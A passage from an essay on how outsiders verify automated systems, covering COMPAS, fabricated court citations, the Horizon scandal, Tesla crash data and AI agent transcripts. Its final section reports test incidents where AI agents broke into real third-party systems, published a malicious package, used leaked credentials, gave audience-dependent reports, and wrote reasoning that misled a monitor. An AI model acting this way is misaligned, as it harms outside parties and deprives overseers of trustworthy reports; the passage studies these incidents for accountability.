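Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

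False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.8, or 53 per cent. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk labels are never wrong. A vendor could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but "high risk" would then mean different things for different defendants, or the score would miss more reoffenders in one group.

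ProPublica's audit established an important fact about COMPAS without the vendor's help. It couldn't establish that COMPAS was unfair, because nobody had specified which of these quantities a fair score must equalise. A judge has reason to care about *v*, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about false positives. Neither better data nor Northpointe's formula would settle which quantity to equalise.

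Other people could check the audit because ProPublica published its data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had applied their two-year cut-off incorrectly, which kept too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, ProPublica's preferred measures, because each is calculated only among people who didn't reoffend or only among people who did. It had a larger effect on how often a high score proved right, which was the measure equivant preferred.

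The data record arrests, and police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. If officers arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and an auditor who has only scores and arrest records can't tell by how much.

### Invented cases in court filings

It is much easier to agree on a standard for legal citations. A case that a lawyer cites has to exist.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted after the challenge.

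The false copies could not protect the lawyers because anyone, including the other side, could look for the cases in collections kept by courts and legal publishers. An outside ledger of an AI agent's actions is useful in the same way, because it gives people a record to check that doesn't come from the party they are checking.

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions like this one, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and a few in which a court discussed unconfirmed AI use. According to Vaquill, a legal software vendor, the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

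The list has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, or about three new entries a day. Charlotin's count stood at 1,455 on 17 May 2026, so the rate had risen to about five a day, where it stayed until October. More people now know to look for false citations, and Charlotin can list only those that somebody noticed, so these figures don't show how often lawyers file invented citations, let alone how often AI models produce them. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check, but an undefended claim may have no opposing lawyer, which leaves the checking to the judge's staff.

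Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two, but checking that it supports the argument can mean reading all of it. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* counts ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones. As AI research tools incorporate real legal databases, the share of misrepresented authorities, which are harder to spot, may grow. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found these tools still had error rates of 17 to 33 per cent. It also quotes a new court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule makes the filing lawyer responsible for checking, but someone else still has to catch lawyers who sign without doing so.

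### The Deloitte report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on its welfare compliance system. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read it and, according to Accounting Times, found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues. He knew the field well enough to be suspicious of publications he had never heard of, and a library catalogue could confirm that they did not exist.

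Rudge had no power over Deloitte, so he went to the press. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the firm would refund part of the fee. The department published a corrected version. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. The original had also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

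The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. An outsider's check of the output had forced the company to reveal part of how it had made the report. In Bovens's terms, the department was the forum that could impose consequences, because it was the paying client, and Rudge's role was closer to that of the audit office.

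Deloitte also said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. This is possible, since consultants can reach a conclusion from interviews and data and then add bad references. But the firm would have wanted to say the same thing if a model had written some of the analysis. Rudge's check could not distinguish between these explanations. Drafts showing which passages came from the model, and what the staff did with them, would have been much better evidence. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada, also appeared to cite fabricated research.

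### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

A mathematical proof is unusual because a reader can, in principle, check it without knowing anything about its author. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 unsolved problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI revised another 14, some to repair a proof and others to correct a statement or a reference.

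It is unclear whether an outsider found the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics papers. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The statement leaves open whether an outside reader, OpenAI's staff or one of its models found the error. The withdrawals still show that public proofs are open to correction.

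*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the manuscripts came with an even better means of checking, a complete proof in Lean, the language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean rejects any proof with a false step, so the sign error was presumably in a manuscript that had no such proof. A person still has to check whether the statement in Lean is the same as the problem that mathematicians wanted to solve. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection.

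Understanding a formal statement can be much less work than reading its proof. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean version of the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the check. A sceptic who understands those nine lines can be confident in the result without reading the proof.

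Checking the other manuscripts still depends on people's time. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, complained in The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026) that a reader who gets stuck on one of these proofs has no one to ask. She also thought the mathematical community could not digest hundreds of papers at once. A company can publish everything outsiders need to find a fault, but much faster than they can read it.

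### What the challengers had in common

All of these challengers, or potential challengers, could get the outputs. Buolamwini and Gebru could use a commercial service, ProPublica could obtain risk scores under Florida's public records law, and the lawyers, Rudge and the mathematicians had the documents. If the county had been allowed to keep its risk scores secret, ProPublica could not have analysed them.

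The outsiders could also compare the outputs with something the maker did not control, such as a collection of court decisions. The comparison was weakest for COMPAS, since arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, and that case led to the longest argument.

Outsiders could see the faults in the outputs they had. Errors affecting a third of darker-skinned women were common enough to detect in a set of 1,270 photographs, and one invented court case was enough to show that a filing was faulty. Other people could usually repeat the checks, which made the findings difficult to dismiss. Verma and colleagues report that when independent researchers found that Twitter's automatic picture cropping favoured white faces, the company's own team confirmed it and Twitter stopped using the algorithm for most previews.

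Finally, someone with the right knowledge had a reason to check. The airline's lawyers were paid to find weaknesses in the claim against their client, and Rudge happened to know the literature. In a field with few specialists, a report with equally bad references might have stayed on the department's website for years.

### Faults that output checks miss

If outsiders lack any one of these advantages, they can miss a serious fault. A fault that affects one face in 100,000, for example, would almost certainly not appear among 1,270 photographs. Rare faults are especially hard to find when they depend on an unusual combination of circumstances. Suppose BankGPT, the invented mortgage assistant, gives dangerous advice only to customers who mention both a divorce and a second mortgage. An outsider could ask it thousands of sensible questions without trying that combination, while the bank might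 notice the pattern after three entries in its complaints file.

Outsiders also have trouble finding faults in outputs that stay private. Each BankGPT customer sees only their own conversation, and most can't tell that the advice was bad. A researcher can open an account and question the assistant, but its answers may differ from those an older version gave customers last spring.

An output check may find a fault without revealing its cause. The error rates would have looked much the same whether the companies had trained their products on too few darker faces, as the lack of such faces in the standard test sets gave reason to suspect, or the products mainly had trouble with dark or badly lit pictures. The two faults call for different repairs. ProPublica similarly complained that without COMPAS's calculations, neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity.

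People can also dispute where a correct output came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that in August 2026 outside mathematicians objected that OpenAI had presented a result as more novel than it was. They could support the objection from the published literature, and OpenAI promised small updates to the paper. An accusation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster is much harder to check. He suspects that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, drew on unpublished drafts he had entered into ChatGPT. OpenAI says his inputs had no influence. The proof is valid either way, so other mathematicians cannot settle the matter by reading it. They would need evidence of what went into the model, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

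## When have a system's own records settled a dispute?

Some disputes depend on evidence that only a system's maker or operator holds. Outsiders have occasionally obtained it and won, usually after years of litigation. The best-documented case involves ordinary accounting software rather than AI, but it is still instructive because people went to prison based on the software's figures while a contractor held its error log.

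### The Post Office's Known Error Log

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon in all its branches, which self-employed subpostmasters ran under contract. Staff entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. When the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall and sometimes prosecuted. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. Horizon could have exposed thefts that had previously gone unnoticed, or its errors could have produced false shortfalls.

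Under a common-law rule, English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu, which ran Horizon for the Post Office, held most of it. According to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a document from the Post Office's own files, subpostmasters could see their branch's transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Only the Post Office could request the fuller audit data, which showed which keys someone had pressed. Horizon also did not let subpostmasters record that they disputed a figure.

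Fujitsu also kept a Known Error Log. Each entry described a problem with Horizon, and support staff linked later reports of the same problem to it. In April 2016 lawyers for a group that grew to 555 claimants asked for the log by name. In the High Court judgment, *Bates v Post Office*, Fraser (2019) traced how the Post Office's replies changed. Its solicitors first answered that the documents were irrelevant, "if they exist". In October 2016 they accepted that the log existed but said its contents had nothing to do with the claim. In July 2017 the Post Office said the log was outside its control and that, as far as it knew, no issue in it could affect branch accounts. At a hearing that October its barrister called the log a red herring and gave the example of a printer that worked only if kicked on the left-hand side.

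The barrister was relying on information Fujitsu had given the Post Office, which was badly wrong. He also suggested getting round the argument by letting the computer experts inspect the log. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, read it at Fujitsu's premises, and in May 2018, two years after asking, the claimants received most of the entries they used at trial. Both sides' experts considered the log highly relevant, and the Post Office's expert called the entries "a rich source of evidence". It also emerged that the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu had entitled it to such records and even provided for access by an opponent's experts, but this was no use to the subpostmasters while the Post Office denied having that right.

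The experts identified many bugs from the log and the linked incident reports, and the Post Office's expert accepted 11 of them in his written evidence. Fraser concluded that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the version of Horizon used until 2010 "was not remotely robust", and that the version used between 2010 and 2017 created a material risk of false shortfalls.

Fujitsu's staff could also change or delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster knowing. Nobody could say with confidence how often they had done this, because no log of such access existed before 2009, and until 2015 the log showed only who had signed on and off. The judge's best estimate, from the experts' evidence, was about once a day over the life of the system. A subpostmaster still could not show that someone had altered her accounts, but the Post Office could no longer say that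 nobody outside her branch could have done so.

The experts agreed that the Known Error Log entries and incident reports were incomplete and gave only "a limited window on what happened". Another 5,000 entries surfaced in October 2019, after the trial had ended, although Fujitsu had said it had not kept them. The Post Office also produced 218,000 error records two weeks before the experts were due to exchange documents. Fraser thought this could only have delayed and disrupted their work. His judgment dealt with Horizon in general and left the cause of each claimant's shortfall undecided.

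An AI system might not leave such a useful log. Fujitsu's staff created an entry because somebody had noticed a symptom, such as accounts that would not balance. When an AI assistant gives plausible but bad advice, there may be no symptom to notice, and a log of known errors may stay empty.

The claimants settled in December 2019 after running out of funding. Legal costs of £46 million left the 555 claimants with less than £12 million, an average of under £22,000 each. The government later offered more compensation, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the convictions from the Horizon years. Disputes over Capture, an older Post Office program, have gone on for longer. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reported in June that the Post Office was objecting to an appeal over a conviction linked to Capture.

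### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts fell back on the common-law presumption that hampered the subpostmasters.

The Ministry of Justice reopened the question in January 2025 with a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Replies were due that April. The ministry still lists the call as closed and has apparently not published a response, so the presumption seems to remain in force in England and Wales.

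Any reform may be narrow. The Expert Witness Institute's notice *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* reports that the ministry wants to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The boundary could be hard to draw. Software generates a risk score, but a log entry giving the time of that score might count as a mere recording. Such entries can be wrong too. Dai and colleagues found a coding agent's software writing misleading logs.

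Probable Futures, a group of academics that replied to the call, wants the burden of proof to move to the prosecution and the software's developers. It also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that errors in probabilistic technology can help a defendant. This matters more for AI than it did for Horizon, because a face-matching system can work exactly as designed and still pick the wrong person in a known share of searches. Proof that it was operating correctly would therefore not show that it had found the right person.

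Reversing the burden of proof would have required prosecutors to show in each contested case that Horizon was reliable, which would have given them a reason to ask Fujitsu about known errors before the defence did. The Post Office could still have misdescribed the log.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but requires an attentive driver. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

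In *Paint It Black*, Kushner (2026) traces Tesla crash data through court files and interviews. Much of the account comes from the plaintiffs' side, because Tesla did not respond to requests for comment. A Tesla's Autopilot computer saves several seconds of video from a crash, along with a record of what the software detected. It should also send a copy to the company. The data is in Tesla's own format, so investigators normally need the company's help to read it.

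Florida police took the computer from the wrecked Tesla. In June 2019 a Tesla technician tried to download the computer's contents for the investigator and reported that the file was corrupted. The technician normally worked on damaged batteries and had no training in recovering data. Tesla gave the police the car's phone and entertainment logs and video from one camera, but no record of what Autopilot had detected. The investigator closed the case the following year.

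Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Tesla said the data it had received did not include the crash snapshot, so it could not produce an "augmented" video, one overlaid with what the software had detected. The police still had the computer, so the plaintiffs' lawyers subpoenaed it, obtained a court order requiring Tesla to cooperate, and recruited a hacker known as GreenTheOnly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart. In 2024 he extracted the data with Tesla's representatives present. A former Secret Service specialist checked the procedure and made forensic copies for the parties.

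The copy contained the snapshot that Tesla said it could not supply. According to the hacker, it also contained entries showing that the car had sent the data and that Tesla had received it. In the reconstructed video, Autopilot detected the end of the road, the stop sign, the parked car and, briefly, the two people behind the car. Autopilot gave no collision warning and did not brake.

Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that the company receives either a complete data set or nothing. He thought the most plausible explanation for the missing part was that someone at Tesla had deleted it, probably in a large batch of files. Tesla told the Washington Post that it had not intentionally suppressed the data and could not find it. Both accounts could be true, since staff who did not know about a batch deletion would search honestly and find nothing. Even then, Tesla had failed to preserve the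 main record of a fatal crash.

The car's records also supported much of Tesla's defence. McGee was driving at 62 miles per hour where the limit was 45, with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control and disabled the emergency braking. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had triggered 23 temporary lockouts, one of them that night, by repeatedly ignoring its warnings to hold the wheel. Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame and that no technology available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

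In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total.

It is unclear how much the recovered data contributed to this verdict. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design faults the judge allowed the jury to consider. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla's own instructions said not to use it, and the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The plaintiffs could have argued both points from the owner's manual and the lockouts. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that two specialists who had not worked on the case, Philip Koopman and Mike Nelson, attributed the verdict to these faults and to Tesla's marketing.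 Neither suggested that the missing data had inflamed the jury, though Koopman had not yet read the transcripts.

The video was probably most useful against Tesla's claim that nothing could have been done, since it showed that the software had already detected the car the Tesla was about to hit. But the recording did not show why the Tesla failed to brake. That explanation came from a Tesla representative, who testified that in 2019 the automatic emergency braking was not designed to act in a collision at a T-junction.

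The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, as Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) reported in February. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Tesla argues that the car had no design defect and that state law does not allow a court to hold the company liable for a driver's error, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*.

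Others have filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes. All these arguments are about legal responsibility and the size of the award, so Tesla could win the appeal without anyone doubting the recovered data.

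### Crash data in Tesla's favour

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila inside. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, confirms that the system he had engaged was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Tesla product that requires constant attention. But data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car hit the house at more than 70 miles per hour.

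Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* notes that Tesla's head of AI had already posted the same account on 22 June, three days after the crash. Benavides's family had waited more than five years for comparable data. The comparison is a little unfair, since Tesla says it could not find the earlier data, but any company has a stronger motive to publish a record quickly when the record clears it. Outsiders therefore need a body like the NTSB to check a company's account, even when it turns out to be right.

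The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash, so The Next Web's summary that the driver caused it, not the software, goes further than the agency has. Pedal data can't show why the driver pressed the accelerator or settle whether the car should have let him reach 70 on a street with a limit of 30. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator in Key Largo, and the jury still held Tesla a third responsible. However, Reuters' *U.S. NTSB closes probe into fatal Tesla 2020 California crash* (2021) reports that the NTSB closed an earlier investigation without taking action after finding that the driver had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator.

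One such finding is weak evidence about Tesla's other crashes. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) counts the Katy crash among 46 special investigations of Tesla's driving systems that the US road safety regulator has opened in the past decade. More than a dozen of the investigated crashes killed at least one person.

Access to records has also corrected an accusation against Tesla. Five police officers sued the company after a 2021 crash near Houston, and their lawyers alleged in a court filing that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data. Kushner's article originally repeated the allegation, but after it was published, the lawyers said they had since learned through the litigation that Tesla had not deleted the data. An outsider who knew only about the Key Largo crash could easily have believed the allegation.

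### Scores that nobody could reproduce

In Houston, teachers challenged an algorithm successfully because the records they needed were secret. Between 2011 and 2015 the city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

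index = estimated effect on test scores / standard error

The district classed teachers with an index of −2.00 or lower as ineffective. A teacher with an estimated effect of −3 points and a standard error of 1.50 would have an index of −2.00. If the standard error were 1.51, the index would be −1.99 and the teacher would not be classed as ineffective. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district changed its policy so that a low score could be a reason not to renew a contract.

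Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which did not verify or audit the scores it received. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. During the litigation, the teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher did, but could not reproduce the scores either.

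The district accepted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct them. It explained that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge considered it a worse problem that, if each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not verify her own without the data behind everyone's.

He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers for using drugs. The laboratory's tests had shown traces of cocaine, but the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeal court had overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are widely accepted, while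 experts still disagreed about whether scores like these measured good teaching.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that does not allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

The May 2017 opinion allowed only the claim about fair procedure to go to trial, and the two sides settled that October. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor able and willing to meet the court's standard.

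The court rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational, since the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with effects on test results. The teachers succeeded because the scores could not be checked, and the court did not find that any score was wrong. They could make that argument only because their employer was a public body and most of them had a legal interest in keeping their jobs. An employee of a private company would need some other rule that penalises secrecy, such as the European rule that a court presumes a product defective if its manufacturer withholds evidence.

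### What the records contributed

| | Horizon | *Benavides v. Tesla* | Houston teachers | Katy crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | Fujitsu, on the Post Office's behalf | Tesla, while police had the car's computer | SAS | The car and Tesla |
| How outsiders got them | Pressure from a judge, then inspection by experts | Subpoena, court order and forensic copy | They got only part, through litigation | Federal investigation |
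| What the records showed | Bugs that could create false shortfalls | Autopilot detected the parked car but did not brake; the driver was speeding | Nothing that the teachers could verify | The driver pressed the accelerator fully |
| What remained open | The cause of each shortfall | Whether Tesla is legally liable, pending the appeal | Whether the scores were right | Why he pressed it, and the probable cause |
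| What followed | Settlement, and later an Act quashing convictions | Verdict of about $243 million, under appeal | Settlement ending dismissals based on the scores | Investigations still open |

The challengers in all three lawsuits also had legal compulsion, money and expert help, so we cannot credit the outcomes to the records alone. A dispute in which one of these was missing would help show how much the records contributed.

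The Key Largo case comes closest to showing the effect of expertise alone. The police had the Autopilot computer within days of the crash, but they depended on Tesla to read it and learned nothing useful. Five years later, an independent expert recovered the crash data from the same computer. Tamper-evident storage would have made little difference, because the problem was that the police could not read the record, not that an alteration had deceived them.

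The subpostmasters had expert help before they had any power to compel disclosure. In 2013 the Post Office appointed the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to investigate. It dismissed the firm in 2015 after the firm criticized its conduct, and a mediation scheme ended without a resolution. The claimants saw the Known Error Log only after they had sued and a judge had pressed the Post Office about it. No single subpostmaster could probably have afforded to sue. A litigation funder backed the group, and the costs consumed most of the settlement. In Houston, a union with more than 6,100 members provided the money.

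The records mattered most in the Horizon case. Subpostmasters had been complaining about false shortfalls for years, and Fraser described the experts' access to the log as central to discovering and investigating the bugs. Without it, the court would have had to weigh the claimants' word against the Post Office's assurances. The recovered data in *Benavides* strengthened a case the plaintiffs could probably have brought anyway, and the Houston teachers needed to show only that they could not access the records.

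### Disputes that leave no public trace

Successful challenges are much easier to find than failed ones. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one of many disputes that end without a public finding. Tesla also settled, the day before trial, with the widow of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in an Autopilot crash in 2018. The public may never learn whether the car's data would have decided either case. People who lack a lawyer or do not know that a log exists leave even less of a public record.

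Suppose 1,000 people have a sound complaint about an automated system. If 900 give up without seeing any records, 90 settle in private, and eight of the remaining ten win in court, the published judgments will show a success rate of 80 per cent, even though fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,000 won a public ruling.

Failed challenges can look like evidence that the system works. Until Horizon's faults were exposed, a subpostmaster who blamed the software and lost was counted as another theft the system had detected. An ombudsman could get a fairer picture by taking every complaint about automated decisions received in one year and counting how many people asked for the records, how many received them, and how many of those who received them won.

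## How reliable are an AI agent's transcripts and written reasoning as a record?

An AI agent writes much of its own record, whereas Fujitsu's support staff wrote the Known Error Log that helped the subpostmasters. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, often unsupervised for hours. When something goes wrong, investigators usually start with the transcript, the stored text of the run, which mixes good evidence of what happened with text that is only the agent's account.

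### Actions, reports and reasoning

A transcript normally has three layers. The surrounding software logs the agent's actions, meaning each command and its result. The agent writes reports, such as messages to people, answers to questions and progress summaries. Most current agents also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act.

These layers conflicted badly in a test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the test, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a piece of secret data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged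 to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.

| Layer | Who or what writes it | What it contained in this case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The surrounding software | The upload, the 15 installations, the use of the credentials | The software can miss or garble events |
| Reports | The agent, for a reader | Answers to investigators, mostly denying any real-world effect | The agent may write what suits its reader or its task |
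| Written reasoning | The agent, while it works | Repeated statements that the internet was simulated | It can omit or misstate what led to the action |

The action log is the most reliable record of what happened, because the agent does not normally write it and outsiders can compare it with records kept elsewhere, such as PyPI's. Its accuracy still depends on the software that produces it, as the misleading logs from SWE-agent showed.

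An agent's reports deserve less trust because their content can depend on who the agent expects to read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how investigators paused copies of the Mythos 5 run and asked whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers. That rose modestly, to 27 per cent, when the investigators described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

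Summaries need particular care because they can carry an agent's mistakes forward. When a run grows too long for a model to process at once, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In a second incident involving Mythos 5, at a British government institute, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. An investigator who read only the summary would have started with the agent's mistake, as the agent did each time it continued from a summary.

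Written reasoning is harder to rank by reliability. An agent uses it to work out what to do, so it often contains things a report would leave out. But it may not mention what determined the agent's next action.

### Looking for break-ins in 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own past tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day, including the one with the malicious package. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not kept the transcripts, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

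However, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts to save time, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports. They recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. The transcript had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised what was in it, and staff found it because an outsider was going to look at the evidence.

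Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

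Finding all four again suggests that the search worked, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The test may also have been easy, because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. Because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, the search provides little evidence about misconduct that needs no internet, such as a false report to a user.

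The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead a model that reads it. Anthropic tried out monitors that read an agent's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

### What did Mythos 5 believe?

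In July Anthropic made a similar mistake. It wrote that Claude had "believed" the real systems to be part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. The distinction matters because a company can fix an operational failure by closing the internet connection, while a fault in the model remains wherever the model is used. In September Anthropic withdrew this judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

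Two experiments did the most to change investigators' understanding of the incident. In one, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

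In the other, investigators reran the model from just before it decided to upload the package, changing what it saw so that the internet looked more clearly real. The model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent without the change. It still went on acting outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, the same as before. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

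That result has a more innocent reading, since a model can write that a target might be real and still treat it as probably fake. In a further variant, a strong enough statement of the facts did change the model's behaviour. The investigators added one line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

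Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in the transcript, 44 came with an internal signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools' output is sometimes fabricated. It also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so the evidence for biased reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for lying.

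In a separate incident, an internal research model's written reasoning had a clear effect on its actions. The model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, and stopped. When investigators reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It stopped every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. Even so, we can't assume in a given case that the stated reason was the one that led to the action.

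Anthropic published the transcript of the malicious-package run, so outsiders can test both its old and new readings. The July reading was also the more flattering of the two, and a company investigating its own model will often be tempted to take such a statement at face value.

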